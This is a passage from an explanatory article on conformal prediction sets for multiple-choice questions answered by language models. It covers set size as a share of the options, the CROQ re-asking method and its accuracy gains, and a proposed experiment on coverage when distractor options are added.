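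Mariya avoids this by reporting set size as a share of the options, next to the share that random sets would need. At a 90% target, Qwen2.5-7B's sets held 63% of the options on English medical questions and 78% on a separate group of Arabic ones. The sets from Jais-adapted-7B, a model extended for Arabic, held 86% and 89%. Random sets need 90% to reach the same target, so Jais's sets were almost uninformative, although their coverage was on target.

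Like MMLU-Pro, the Arabic benchmark mixes questions with different numbers of options, in this case four, five and six. With a single threshold, LAC would tend to cover the correct answer too rarely on questions with more options and too often on questions with fewer. A separate threshold for each number of options would fix this, but Mariya's test has only two six-option questions to calibrate on. Vishwakarma and colleagues leave thresholds for varying numbers of options to future work.

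### Asking again with fewer options

Prediction sets can also reduce the harm that extra options do. In conformal revision of questions (CROQ), a method from Vishwakarma and colleagues, the model first answers the full question, and calibration gives a prediction set. If the set contains at least two options but not all of them, the program relabels those options starting from A and asks the model again. Otherwise it keeps the original answer.

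Suppose the program re-asks half of the questions in a test. The set contains the correct answer to 96% of these, and when it does, the model picks that answer 60% of the time, so its accuracy on them is 57.6%. If its accuracy on the same questions was 55% before, accuracy on the whole test rises by 1.3 points. If the model had picked the correct answer only 57% of the time when the set contained it, accuracy would have fallen slightly, because the loss on the 4% of re-asked questions without their correct option would have exceeded the gain on the others.

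On MMLU, CROQ made little difference with 4 options but raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy by 3.1 points with 10 options and 4.6 points with 15. Phi-3-mini had lost 16.8 points when the list grew from 4 options to 15, and fewer lucky guesses explain about 7 of those points. Re-asking therefore recovered roughly half of the remaining loss, in line with the gains from Lin and colleagues' staged comparison. Gemma-2 gained almost nothing because its sets still contained 78% of the options.

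Smaller sets make CROQ more useful. When Vishwakarma and colleagues trained a small network to produce scores that give smaller sets, Gemma-2's average set on ten-option questions shrank from 7.79 options to 6.08, and its accuracy after re-asking rose from 53.9% to 57.9%. Across three benchmarks, three models and three list lengths, CROQ with the models' own probabilities raised accuracy in 19 of 27 cases, 9 of them significantly, and none of the drops was significant. The coverage guarantee applies to the first-round set but not to the final answer.

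### The missing experiment

None of these studies calibrates on four-option questions and then measures coverage on the same questions with added distractors. Vishwakarma and colleagues recalibrated for each number of options, which shows that coverage can be restored but not how much it falls if the old threshold is kept. Guo and colleagues added distractors to medical questions but measured accuracy and abstention rather than coverage.

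In the closest test, *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) added an option to abstain at a random position in medical questions and measured set size with LAC and APS at a 90% coverage target. The sets generally grew, and by much more than they did after removing key details from the question. The researchers interpret this as greater uncertainty, but some of the growth comes from having another option, because random sets with 90% coverage average 3.6 options out of four and 4.5 out of five.

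The wording of an option that lets the model reject the others probably matters as well. When Guo and colleagues removed the correct answer from clinical cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time but "I don't know" only a quarter of the time. A prediction set could include one phrase and leave out the other.

A direct experiment would keep the questions fixed, set the threshold with four options and measure coverage with ten, then recalibrate with ten and report the share of options kept. Repeating this with weak and strong distractors would separate the effect of adding options from the effect of how plausible they are. One strong distractor that draws probability away from the correct answer could reduce coverage more than six weak ones, as it can with accuracy.
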